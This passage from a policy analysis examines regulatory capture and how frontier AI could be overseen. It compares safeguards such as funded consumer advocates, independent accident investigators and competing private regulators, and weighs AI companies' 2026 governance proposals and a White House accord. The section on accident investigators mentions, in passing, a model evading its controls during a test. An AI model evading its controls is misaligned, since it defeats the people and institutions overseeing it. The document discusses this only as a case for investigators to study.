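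For testimony, Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a particular source made a claim as the evidence, and asking how likely that source was to make it under each explanation. If a campaign group would have alleged capture whether or not it had occurred, its allegation has a likelihood ratio near 1, though a document it publishes may have a much higher one. Two monitors with opposite sympathies could also score the same evidence separately, using thresholds they had agreed in advance, and publish both scores with a list of their funders.

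Finally, open institutions disclose more evidence against themselves than closed ones do. An agency that publishes its calendars, drafts and contracts may show four of the ten signs, while one that publishes almost nothing shows only one. Research can miss cases in a similar way. Tran and colleagues studied only AI dockets that had led to some government response. That suited their question, but their sample would not include an agency that companies had persuaded to do nothing.

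The investigator should therefore record how many signs they could check at each institution. Finding four of ten signs at the open agency and one of two at the closed one would be no reason to think the open agency is worse. Comparisons between institutions should use only signs visible at both. A refusal to release records is weak evidence by itself, because agencies with nothing to hide often refuse too, but it is a good reason to make a formal request and note the agency's explanation.

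## Institutional designs that have limited capture

The best-tested safeguard against capture is the Gujarat system of picking auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, which researchers tested in a randomised experiment. Few other designs have been tested this way. Some have been studied through natural experiments, in which a law or event changed conditions for some people but not others. The rest depend on case studies or argument alone. Moss and Carpenter suspect that regulators' existing defences work better than most people assume, and warn reformers to consider them before changing anything.

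### Paying people to oppose the industry

American insurance regulators have long experience with publicly supported consumer representatives. Daniel Schwarcz describes two kinds in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014). In proxy advocacy, an independent government office argues for the public. In tripartite programmes, the government helps private groups take part, for instance by making sure they recover their costs.

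Texas uses proxy advocacy through its Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC). In *OPIC's 2023 Achievements* (2024), the office reported that its 12 staff had reviewed almost 1,500 filings in a year and saved consumers more than $14.7 million, or nearly $15 for each dollar of its budget. Such an office is vulnerable because the government can close it. According to Insurance Journal (2008), the staff of a state review commission recommended abolishing OPIC and moving its work into the insurance department, whose decisions OPIC was supposed to question, but the commission did not support the idea.

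Under California's tripartite programme, consumer groups have been able since 1988 to challenge an insurer's proposed rates and recover their costs from the insurer if they made a "substantial contribution". Lehmann and Adams (2024), in *The Questionable Value of California's Rate Intervenors*, put these payments at $23.3 million since 2003 for 177 successful challenges, or about $131,000 each. A letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024) credits two of the groups with saving consumers nearly $6.5 billion over two decades. That would be roughly $280 for every dollar paid, but the savings estimate depends on what the regulator would have approved without the groups, which nobody can observe.

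Lehmann and Adams blame the challenges for slow decisions. Homeowners' insurance filings took 236 days on average over five years, longer than in any state but Colorado. But they also report that the department routinely asks insurers to waive the approval deadline, so the groups cannot be the only cause. The programme's narrow membership is a more serious problem. One group, Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the law that created the programme, received 87% of the $12.2 million paid from 2013 to 2023. Judges at the department have sometimes criticised its work, and one called its actuarial analysis "without merit".

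The regulator also decides whether its critics can take part and get paid. In October 2023 the insurance commissioner refused Consumer Watchdog's petition to challenge a filing. The department then rewrote the programme's rules and submitted them for approval in April 2026. *The California Department of Insurance Submits Its Final Proposal* (Baysinger, Duchene and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as more transparency and accountability. Consumer Watchdog objects that groups' pay will no longer be predictable and that they could lose money for disagreeing with the commissioner in good faith. Either way, a body other than the regulator should probably decide the payments.

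The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, where state regulators work together, has a consumer programme. In 2009 a consumer advocate told PropertyCasualty360 that over a thousand industry representatives worked on the association's meetings, while the whole consumer budget was $120,000. By 2015 the programme had 20 funded and 10 unfunded consumer representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *NAIC Names 2015 Consumer Representatives*.

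*The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) reports that Schwarcz saw considerable potential in several of these programmes and thought the two most successful forms would work best together. His evidence comes from case studies, and he had been one of the association's funded representatives.

The European Union funds European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment on technical standards committees. The evidence for this design also comes from case studies. On JTC 21, the small-business organisation held the influential post of convenor, but the trade unions' organisation had too few experts to influence every national vote. The groups also depend on money from the Commission, whose decisions on standards they may want to criticise.

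### State officials and devil's advocates

State and local officials can oppose an industry at little extra cost because they already have staff and legal knowledge. Moss and Carpenter report that Yackee's study of federal transport rules led her to think these officials' comments "may provide a foil to business interests". This is case-study evidence, and Wallach's criticism of her work applies here too. If her data cannot identify capture, they cannot show that state officials prevented it.

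States can also be too close to their own industries. Whitehouse and Leach (2013), in *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recall that a few states supervised their savings and loan associations too leniently in the 1970s and 1980s, which added to a federal insurance fund's losses. California probably knows more about frontier AI companies than any other state, but it also has the most to lose if they leave.

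Kwak suggests countering cultural capture by putting independent devil's advocates inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view. Psychologists have tested the idea on small groups of students and managers, but not on regulators. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people told to argue as devil's advocates.

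When a devil's advocate fails, it is usually because people discount the objections as part of the advocate's job. Israel's military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and still had one when Hamas surprised it in 2023. An AI safety institute could reduce this risk by choosing an advocate who already doubts the result and requiring the testers to answer the objections in writing. This would take a few days of an expert's time for each report.

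### Several regulators for one industry

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that splitting oversight of an industry among several regulators makes collusion harder. Each regulator has only part of the information, so it has less freedom to favour a company, and the company must collude with more than one of them. But if McCarty is right that regulators often favour industry because they lack expertise, splitting oversight could leave each regulator weaker and more dependent on the company. Moss and Carpenter warn that outsiders may find it hard to tell which of these problems an agency has, although the two need different remedies.

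The natural experiment with American bank examiners supports dividing supervision between regulators on a fixed rotation, because the rotation exposed the states' leniency. The results look much worse when companies can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its bank's charter, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. Marcelo Rezende (2014), an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that supervisors rated banks that had just switched to them better than similar banks they already supervised. Banks that switched also failed more often than others with the same rating.

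Congress has made it hard for a bank under a formal enforcement order to change regulators. An AI law could similarly stop a developer from changing evaluators after a bad result.

### Central review that also covers inaction

In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major rules before agencies issue them, so a company that has won over a specialist agency still has to get the rule past OIRA. *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?* (Livermore and Revesz, 2013) argues that OIRA can resist capture because it deals with many industries, compares costs with benefits, and has usually taken its directors from universities instead of interest groups.

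This protects the public only against bad rules that an agency proposes. In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), Livermore and Revesz point out that companies may seek delayed or weak regulation as often as excessive regulation. Courts currently defer heavily to agencies that deny petitions for new rules. Livermore and Revesz would let OIRA review petitions that agencies had denied or left unanswered. Petitioners could explain, at a meeting partly open to the public, why a rule's benefits would exceed its costs. The proposal would be useful against corrosive capture, since a blocked rule leaves no text for an investigator to trace.

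The case for extending review rests on argument rather than evidence, and OIRA's record is a reason for caution. Ketcham-Colwill (2015), in *Presidential Influence over Agency Rulemaking Through Regulatory Review*, complains that the office delays rules indefinitely and that nobody is accountable for what happens to them there. Steinzor (2012) would end OIRA's role and let the president work through the appointees who run the agencies. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that lobbying during review was associated with larger changes to rules, which suggests that companies can influence generalist reviewers too.

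For AI, the bigger danger may be political control. The White House already appears to have restricted what the US government's AI testing centre publishes, so a White House office would be a poor judge of whether the centre had good reasons for keeping quiet. A legislature's auditor might be a better judge.

### An accident investigator outside the regulator

A regulator that investigates accidents may have to expose its own mistakes. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door's locking system, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted informal assurances from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris and the plane crashed, killing 346 people. A law that took effect in 1975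 moved the board out of the Transportation Department so that it could freely criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA.

The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence but cannot make rules. It publishes its recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to reply to them, so a refusal becomes public. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the board recommended that the FAA make Boeing re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault, which the FAA's own certification process had accepted.

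The evidence for separating accident investigators from regulators comes from case studies. Flying has become much safer since the National Transportation Safety Board became independent in 1975, but too much else has changed to say how much of the improvement is due to the board. The board costs about $140 million a year, some fourteen times what the US government's AI testing centre receives, though it covers every kind of transport. Its main weakness is that the regulator can ignore its recommendations or take years to act on them. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA flight in 1996, the board called for measures against flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA did not require them until 2008. The board also relies on manufacturers and airlines to lend experts to its investigations, which gives these companies early access to the evidence and a chance to influence how investigators interpret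 it.

If the rules are meant to prevent disasters, an AI investigator would have to study smaller incidents before one occurs, such as a model evading its controls during a test. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some serious incidents, but someone would need the power to inspect the developers' records of them.

### Cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules

Cooling-off periods make a job in industry less valuable to an official by delaying it or limiting what the official can do in it. In the United States, senior officials must wait at least a year before lobbying their former agency. This rule applies only above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, found federal salaries bunched just below that level, mostly in agencies with broad powers that deal with high-paying industries. Some officials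 had apparently accepted lower pay to stay exempt from the rule.

Restrictions on lobbying after leaving office can also deter people from seeking it. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2025) compared American states that introduced such restrictions for former legislators at different times. After a state adopted a restriction, fewer new candidates ran and more elections went uncontested. The study covered politicians, and technical experts with better outside offers could respond more or less strongly.

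Neither study shows that a cooling-off period changes officials' decisions. There is some indirect evidence from the patent office, where favouritism rose when private firms were hiring. A rule that made those jobs less attractive would probably have reduced it. The same rule could backfire at an agency like the Securities and Exchange Commission, where some lawyers seem to have been tougher because they wanted to impress specialist law firms.

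The evidence on conflict-of-interest rules is more direct and comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied committee votes from 2001 to 2004. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs in most cases, but would not have changed any outcome. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied about 15 years of votes and found that members voted for the company's drug 52% of the time on average. Those with financial ties only to that company did so 63% of the time, and those who sat only on that company's advisory boards did so 76% of the time. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

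These case studies cover one agency, and a company may recruit advisers who already like its products. The results still suggest that excluding everyone with an industry tie would remove many people who voted no differently from their colleagues. In 2007 Congress limited the FDA's power to grant exceptions, then lifted the limit in 2012 after complaints that the agency could not fill its committees. An AI regulator with few experts to choose from should worry most about those who depend on a single developer.

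Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier than excluding people who have them, but it can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is therefore safest when the recipient can also check the evidence or ask someone else.

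### Published meeting logs

Meeting logs can help outsiders detect possible capture by showing who has access to officials. US financial agencies published logs of their meetings while writing the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec used these logs to show that banks and their representatives dominated the meetings. Her study does not show that publishing the logs changed officials' decisions.

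Agencies should start logging meetings with lobbyists before they propose a rule. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2014) explains that lobbyists use private conversations at that stage to shape a proposal or keep a subject off the agenda. One of two Senate bills on capture introduced in 2011, described in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture*, would have made agencies report who commented on each rule and whether those commenters affected it. Reporting who commented is clerical work, but reporting whether they affected the rule would require an agency to judge its own susceptibility to influence. A log of meetings that includes the documents handed over at each would be more useful, because others could make that judgement.

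### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the outcome, such as high confidence that a model cannot help terrorists make biological weapons, and each regulator would develop its own way of achieving it. Companies could switch regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but not on how well they protected the public, because any that missed the government's target would lose its licence. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would cover.

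Hadfield and Clark argue that the industry has the money and talent to invent better tests, and that governments do not. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose each other's cheating. But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator that needs customers has a reason to be lenient, and cite the credit-rating agencies before 2008 as a warning. They add that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate.

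Studies of similar markets mostly support the worry about leniency. In New York, car owners choose among private garages that the state licenses to test emissions. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

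Competition had a better effect on ratings of insurance companies. When Standard & Poor's entered that market, it required more of insurers for a similar rating than the established agency, A.M. Best, did, according to Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012). Strong insurers were willing to be rated by the tougher standard to show customers they were safer than their rivals. An AI company might do the same if its customers cared enough about safety. But an unsafe model may harm people who aren't customers and have no say in which regulator the company hires.

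The government could also change how it pays the private regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two schemes. Suppose careful testing costs a regulator 1 more than careless testing, careless testing catches nothing, and companies behave safely only if they see that their regulator is careful. The government first offers a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. A careful regulator deters the companies, so it finds nothing to report and loses 1. A careless one earns 0, so regulators become careless.

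Now suppose the government pays every regulator 1.2, but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. The careful regulator makes 0.2 and the careless one still makes 0. More generally, if *d* is the extra cost of careful testing and *p* is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company, the payment must be more than

*d* ÷ (1 − *p*²)

With *d* at 1, the payment has to exceed 1 if careless regulators catch no unsafe companies, and 1.33 if they catch half, because catching some lets them keep their pay more often. In the simulations, this scheme made many but not all regulators careful.

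The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than exist at the frontier. It also assumes that the government can find violations that a private regulator missed, but a government able to do that already has much of the expertise it hoped to buy. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials would need their own technical staff. The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence also has little force if nobody else can do the work. The natural experiments on ratings have had mixed results, and the case for the regulatory market still rests only on an argument supported by a model.

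### Which designs suit AI

| Design | Best evidence | What it needs | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded public representatives | Case studies | Experts without ties, and an independent paymaster | A few experts, no paymaster |
| State and local officials | Case study | Technical staff outside the national government | In very few places |
| Devil's advocates | Experiments on small groups | A real sceptic, and a duty to reply | Easy to arrange |
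| Several regulators | Natural experiment in banking | Enough experts for each, and no choice for companies | Only by sharing staff across borders |
| Central review of inaction | Argument | A reviewer free of political control | Not in the White House |
| Separate accident investigator | Case studies | Incident reports and access to records | Some reports, little access |
| Cooling-off periods | Natural experiment on recruitment, not decisions | Other attractive employers | Few |
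| Conflict-of-interest rules | Case studies of drug committees | Substitutes for excluded experts | Few |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Laboratory experiment, with harmful effects | Readers who can check the evidence | Rarely |
| Meeting logs | Case study of detection | Complete records | Easy to arrange |
| Competing private regulators | Natural experiments on ratings, with mixed results | Many companies, many regulators, expert government | No |

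A safety institute could start with devil's advocates and meeting logs. Both are cheap and take little expert time away from testing, so little is lost if they prove useless. A separate investigator would cost much more but would be worth setting up early, because it could study incidents that the institute itself handled badly, and rules about keeping records must be in place before an incident happens.

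The strongest argument against setting up several national regulators or imposing long cooling-off periods is that experts are scarce. If only three or four frontier companies could employ a researcher, a two-year ban on joining any of them after leaving government might keep the researcher from entering government at all. Taking officials off cases that involve a future employer would address the same conflict of interest with less risk of deterring researchers.

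The best reason to take regulatory markets seriously is that fixed test methods go out of date when technology changes fast. These markets might work for the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, which could support several private regulators and where a government can measure many of the outcomes. But the handful of companies building frontier models could too easily become a private regulator's only customers.

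## Judging the oversight that AI companies propose for themselves

In 2026 the largest AI companies proposed how the government should oversee them. An investigator can compare their plans on six points: who funds the overseer, who picks the evaluators, whether anyone can block a release, what developers must publish, who may challenge a decision, and what the plan would cost a small developer.

Anthropic and Google wrote the most detailed plans, both in June 2026. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a government agency that could act against dangerous models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), a private body under federal supervision. The answers for OpenAI and Meta come mostly from *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the positions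 of five companies.

| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds the overseer? | Government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators | The industry | Government | No overseer |
| Who picks the evaluators? | The developer, or an agency at random | The developer | Government runs its own tests | No outside evaluators |
| Can it block a release? | Yes, on listed grounds | No clear power | Unclear | No |
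| What must developers publish? | Safety framework, test results, regular risk reports | Safety framework | Safety framework | Nothing specified |
| Who may challenge a decision? | Developers, in court | Developers, before an audit report is final | Unclear | No decision to challenge |
| What does a small developer pay? | Nothing, below set limits | The same duties as a large one, if its model is at the frontier | Unclear | Nothing |

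Short summaries can make these plans sound firmer than they are. Pielemeier and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators among Anthropic's proposals, but Anthropic wrote only that agencies "could" assign highly rated evaluators at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's plan would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The arrangement would be close to the one that worked in Gujarat if evaluators were randomly assigned and paid from a pooled fund, but would otherwise resemble the one that failed there. An investigator should therefore check whether a bill includes both features.

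Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries and so attract experts whom a government agency could not afford. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not give the proportions. The bodies that Google cites as models differ on this point. Industry representatives sit on the board of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers, but public members must outnumber them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, has no industry seats. Congress created it in 2002 after scandals discredited the auditors' self-regulation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints all its members. Google also lists the American Medical Association, which does not license doctors.

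Making a board independent does not fully protect it from the influence of the companies it oversees. Some of the accounting board's staff leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms it inspects, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Several of the people involved had moved from the board to KPMG or hoped to.

OpenAI would avoid industry funding by building up the government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. An analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint reads like a list of obligations but is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Funding is surely one of these prerequisites, since the centre's budget is small.

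### Blocking a release

Anthropic offers legislators a range of options for blocking models. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

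Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. One would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. If the paperwork was in order and the evaluator called a model safe, officials who disagreed could do nothing. This restraint would be reasonable if the evaluator were randomly assigned, but risky if the developer had chosen it. Another restraint would forbid the agency to treat a developer worse for reasons unrelated to its models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, because in the same month the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend exports of two models. But the rule would also protect the public from an agency that favours some developers over others.

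Google proposes that developers attest, before releasing a materially new model, that they followed their own safety frameworks. Pielemeier and colleagues read this as certification rather than a power to block release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a model were delayed by even a month. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials might then learn of a danger earlier than they would from a test just before release. But they could not stop the release, and they would rely on Meta's own staff to explain what they were seeing.

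### What outsiders could see and challenge

Anthropic's proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and evaluators to publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were justified. But evaluators could not disclose confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". An evaluator who discovered that new models were falling below a law's computing threshold, as most of Anthropic's did in California, might therefore not be free to say so.

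Google wants audit reports to go to the FARO in confidence, after the audited company has had a chance to fix what the auditor found. The accounting board that Google cites is more open. It publishes much of each inspection report, and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret only if the firm corrects them within a year. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs describes the audits as "voluntary" (Walker, 2026), although the FARO's members would in principle have to follow its rules.

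Both companies would let developers contest findings against them, but neither would give the public a way to contest a decision to allow a dangerous model. Livermore and Revesz wanted to close the same gap in White House review.

Google's plan could also affect which harms regulators consider. It reserves the new body for national security risks and leaves most other uses of AI to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The narrow scope is defensible, since an agency that tried to cover every use of AI would probably do it badly. An investigator should still record Google's role in setting that scope as agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts on US AI policy mentioned most.

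### The draft bill Anthropic sent to Congress

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. A clause-by-clause comparison shows differences between the two documents.

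| Subject | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Risk needed to block a model | A "significant risk" of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Paying evaluators | Government or pooled funding | Developers may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Override them only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Override some of them |

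In June, Anthropic suggested that an imminent risk could let the agency act before a court ruled. The draft made imminent risk a condition for blocking a model at all. A model that steadily made biological weapons easier to build might pose a serious risk but not an imminent one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and thought the company's business interests had prevailed. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft put the framework into legislative language for a few offices that had asked for it, and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its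 Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted this reply and objected that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

This was a request and not a rule, so it cannot be capture yet, but it shows why meeting logs should include the documents companies hand over. Without the leak, anyone judging Anthropic's position would have relied on the June framework.

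Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

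How such a wait affects competition depends on who must observe it. Rivals could catch up if it bound only the company with the strongest model, but it could help preserve the leaders' positions if it bound every frontier developer equally. An investigator should check which companies any later bill would bind. Congress may well produce such a bill, because Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

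### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check this again. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

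The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Published accounts of the one-page text mention no enforcer, no penalty, no duty to publish the audits and no rule about who picks or pays the auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he named no members.

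Board oversight, the last layer of control, is weaker at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him. Meta's signature is still worth recording, because Zuckerberg's policy essay does not mention external audits. Investigators can ask each signatory whom it has hired as an auditor, on what terms, and what the auditor has reported to the board.

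The signatories already disagree about what the accord is for. Its text allows that laws may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If companies later cite the accord as a reason not to pass a law, it will have helped to prevent binding rules, as in corrosive capture. Showing intent would require evidence that they signed it for that purpose. The signatories had access that most people lack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that money bought the accord's mild terms, since Trump already opposed new AI safety rules.

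### Exempting safety cooperation from antitrust law

Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, so some companies may hesitate to share safety research. The policy researcher Dean Ball raises this problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and suggests passing the information through a government or private intermediary. The other proposed solution is an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation.

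Narrow antitrust exemptions have precedents. Since 2015, American companies have been able to share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Letting AI companies exchange test methods and incident reports would be similar. But some proposals for slowing AI development depend on companies agreeing to delay new models. Such an agreement is much riskier, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may also be protecting their profits.

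The four largest American carmakers and their trade association agreed to share pollution-control research, and in 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay the controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. To guard against similar misuse, an antitrust exemption for AI should list the information that companies may exchange, let small developers take part, require minutes that officials can read, and expire unless Congress renews it. If companies want to coordinate release dates, a public body should approve each agreement and publish its reasons.

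### The dispute over motive

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to hurt its competitors since at least October 2025, when he wrote on X that it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from SB 53. Axios reported that Sacks also called the November outline "regulatory capture".

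Cohere, a Canadian competitor much smaller than the leading companies, has also objected. It asked in a published response who gets to define the rules for AI, which Pielemeier and colleagues cite as an example of pushback. Cohere and Anthropic both have an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make either of them wrong. Carney's (2026) Washington Examiner article, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that industry has no need to capture these regulations because it created them. The argument fits Posner's narrow use of the term "regulatory capture" and is a good reason to find out who wrote a bill's first draft.

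Other critics worry more about having no binding rules. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue that Congress should act quickly and include civil society and the people AI affects. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, the former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler argues against relying on companies to regulate themselves. On this view, an accusation of capture can serve the industry if it discourages legislators from passing any law.

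The companies asking for rules cite the danger of catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI is moving far faster than political institutions. He was working on AI risk by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so the company's profits cannot have caused his original concern, but they could still influence which rules he finds sensible. He also writes that a reputation for responsible practices has helped Anthropic recruit staff, so asking for regulation may bring commercial benefits even if no law passes.

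Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its sincerity than arguments. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, much less than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require of everyone. The shorter wait is understandable, since a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, but it is also weaker evidence of sincerity.

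### Does a company's support for a rule show capture?

A company may support a rule because it believes in it, expects a harsher one otherwise, already complies with it, or hopes it will hurt competitors, so support is weak evidence of entry-barrier capture. Suppose a company supports 60% of the rules that would mainly burden its rivals and 40% of those that would mainly protect the public. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so its support for a rule would raise an estimated 20% probability of entry-barrier capture to only 27%. Looking only at support would also miss any harm done by a company that opposed every rule.

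The rule's features are more informative, starting with who bears its costs. In this invented example, safety tests and paperwork cost every developer $30 million a year. In the last column, a fee proportional to revenue replaces that fixed cost.

| Developer's annual revenue | Fixed cost, no exemption | Fixed cost, exemption below $500 million | Fee of 0.05% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
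| $1 billion | 3% | 3% | 0.05% |
| $100 million | 30% | Nothing | 0.05% |

The exemption protects start-ups but not medium-sized companies, which may be more serious competitors. A fee could fund evaluators fairly, but each company would still have fixed costs, such as securing its own computers.

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. This counts against Sacks's claim about start-ups, but it also means that a company below both financial limits could build a dangerous model without being covered. Google's plan has no exemption by size, and its board would give established companies a say over standards that newcomers must meet, so there is more reason to suspect that it would act as a barrier to entry. Google's proposed starting threshold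 of 10²⁶ operations would also have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though Google wants to replace it quickly with a test of what a model can do. Microsoft's 2023 plan would require licences for both powerful models and the data centres that train them, and an investigator would want to know how many companies could qualify for them.

Some requirements burden a type of developer regardless of its size. Ball notes that developers who let anyone download their models often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. If a law required risk to be assessed with a model's safeguards on, Anthropic's closed models could pass while an equally capable downloadable model failed. That might be the right result for safety, but it would also help Anthropic. The investigator should ask whether independent researchers support the distinction, and whether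 developers of downloadable models could realistically comply.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball argues against giving one agency control over frontier AI, because a central regulator would adapt too slowly and would be a political mistake. Recent events lend some support to the political argument. The US government has already removed a testing director, reportedly over his past employer, and restricted the models of a company it was in dispute with. An agency that could block any model would give future governments, and companies with connections to them, more power of this kind.

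Ball also thinks that thresholds based on individual models become less suitable over time. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for the largest companies will cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply, creating an unintended barrier to entry. Thresholds can also be too narrow, and many did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later stages of training. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of models, and Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly do this.

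Under his proposal, the government would license several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Developers would join voluntarily, unlike in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

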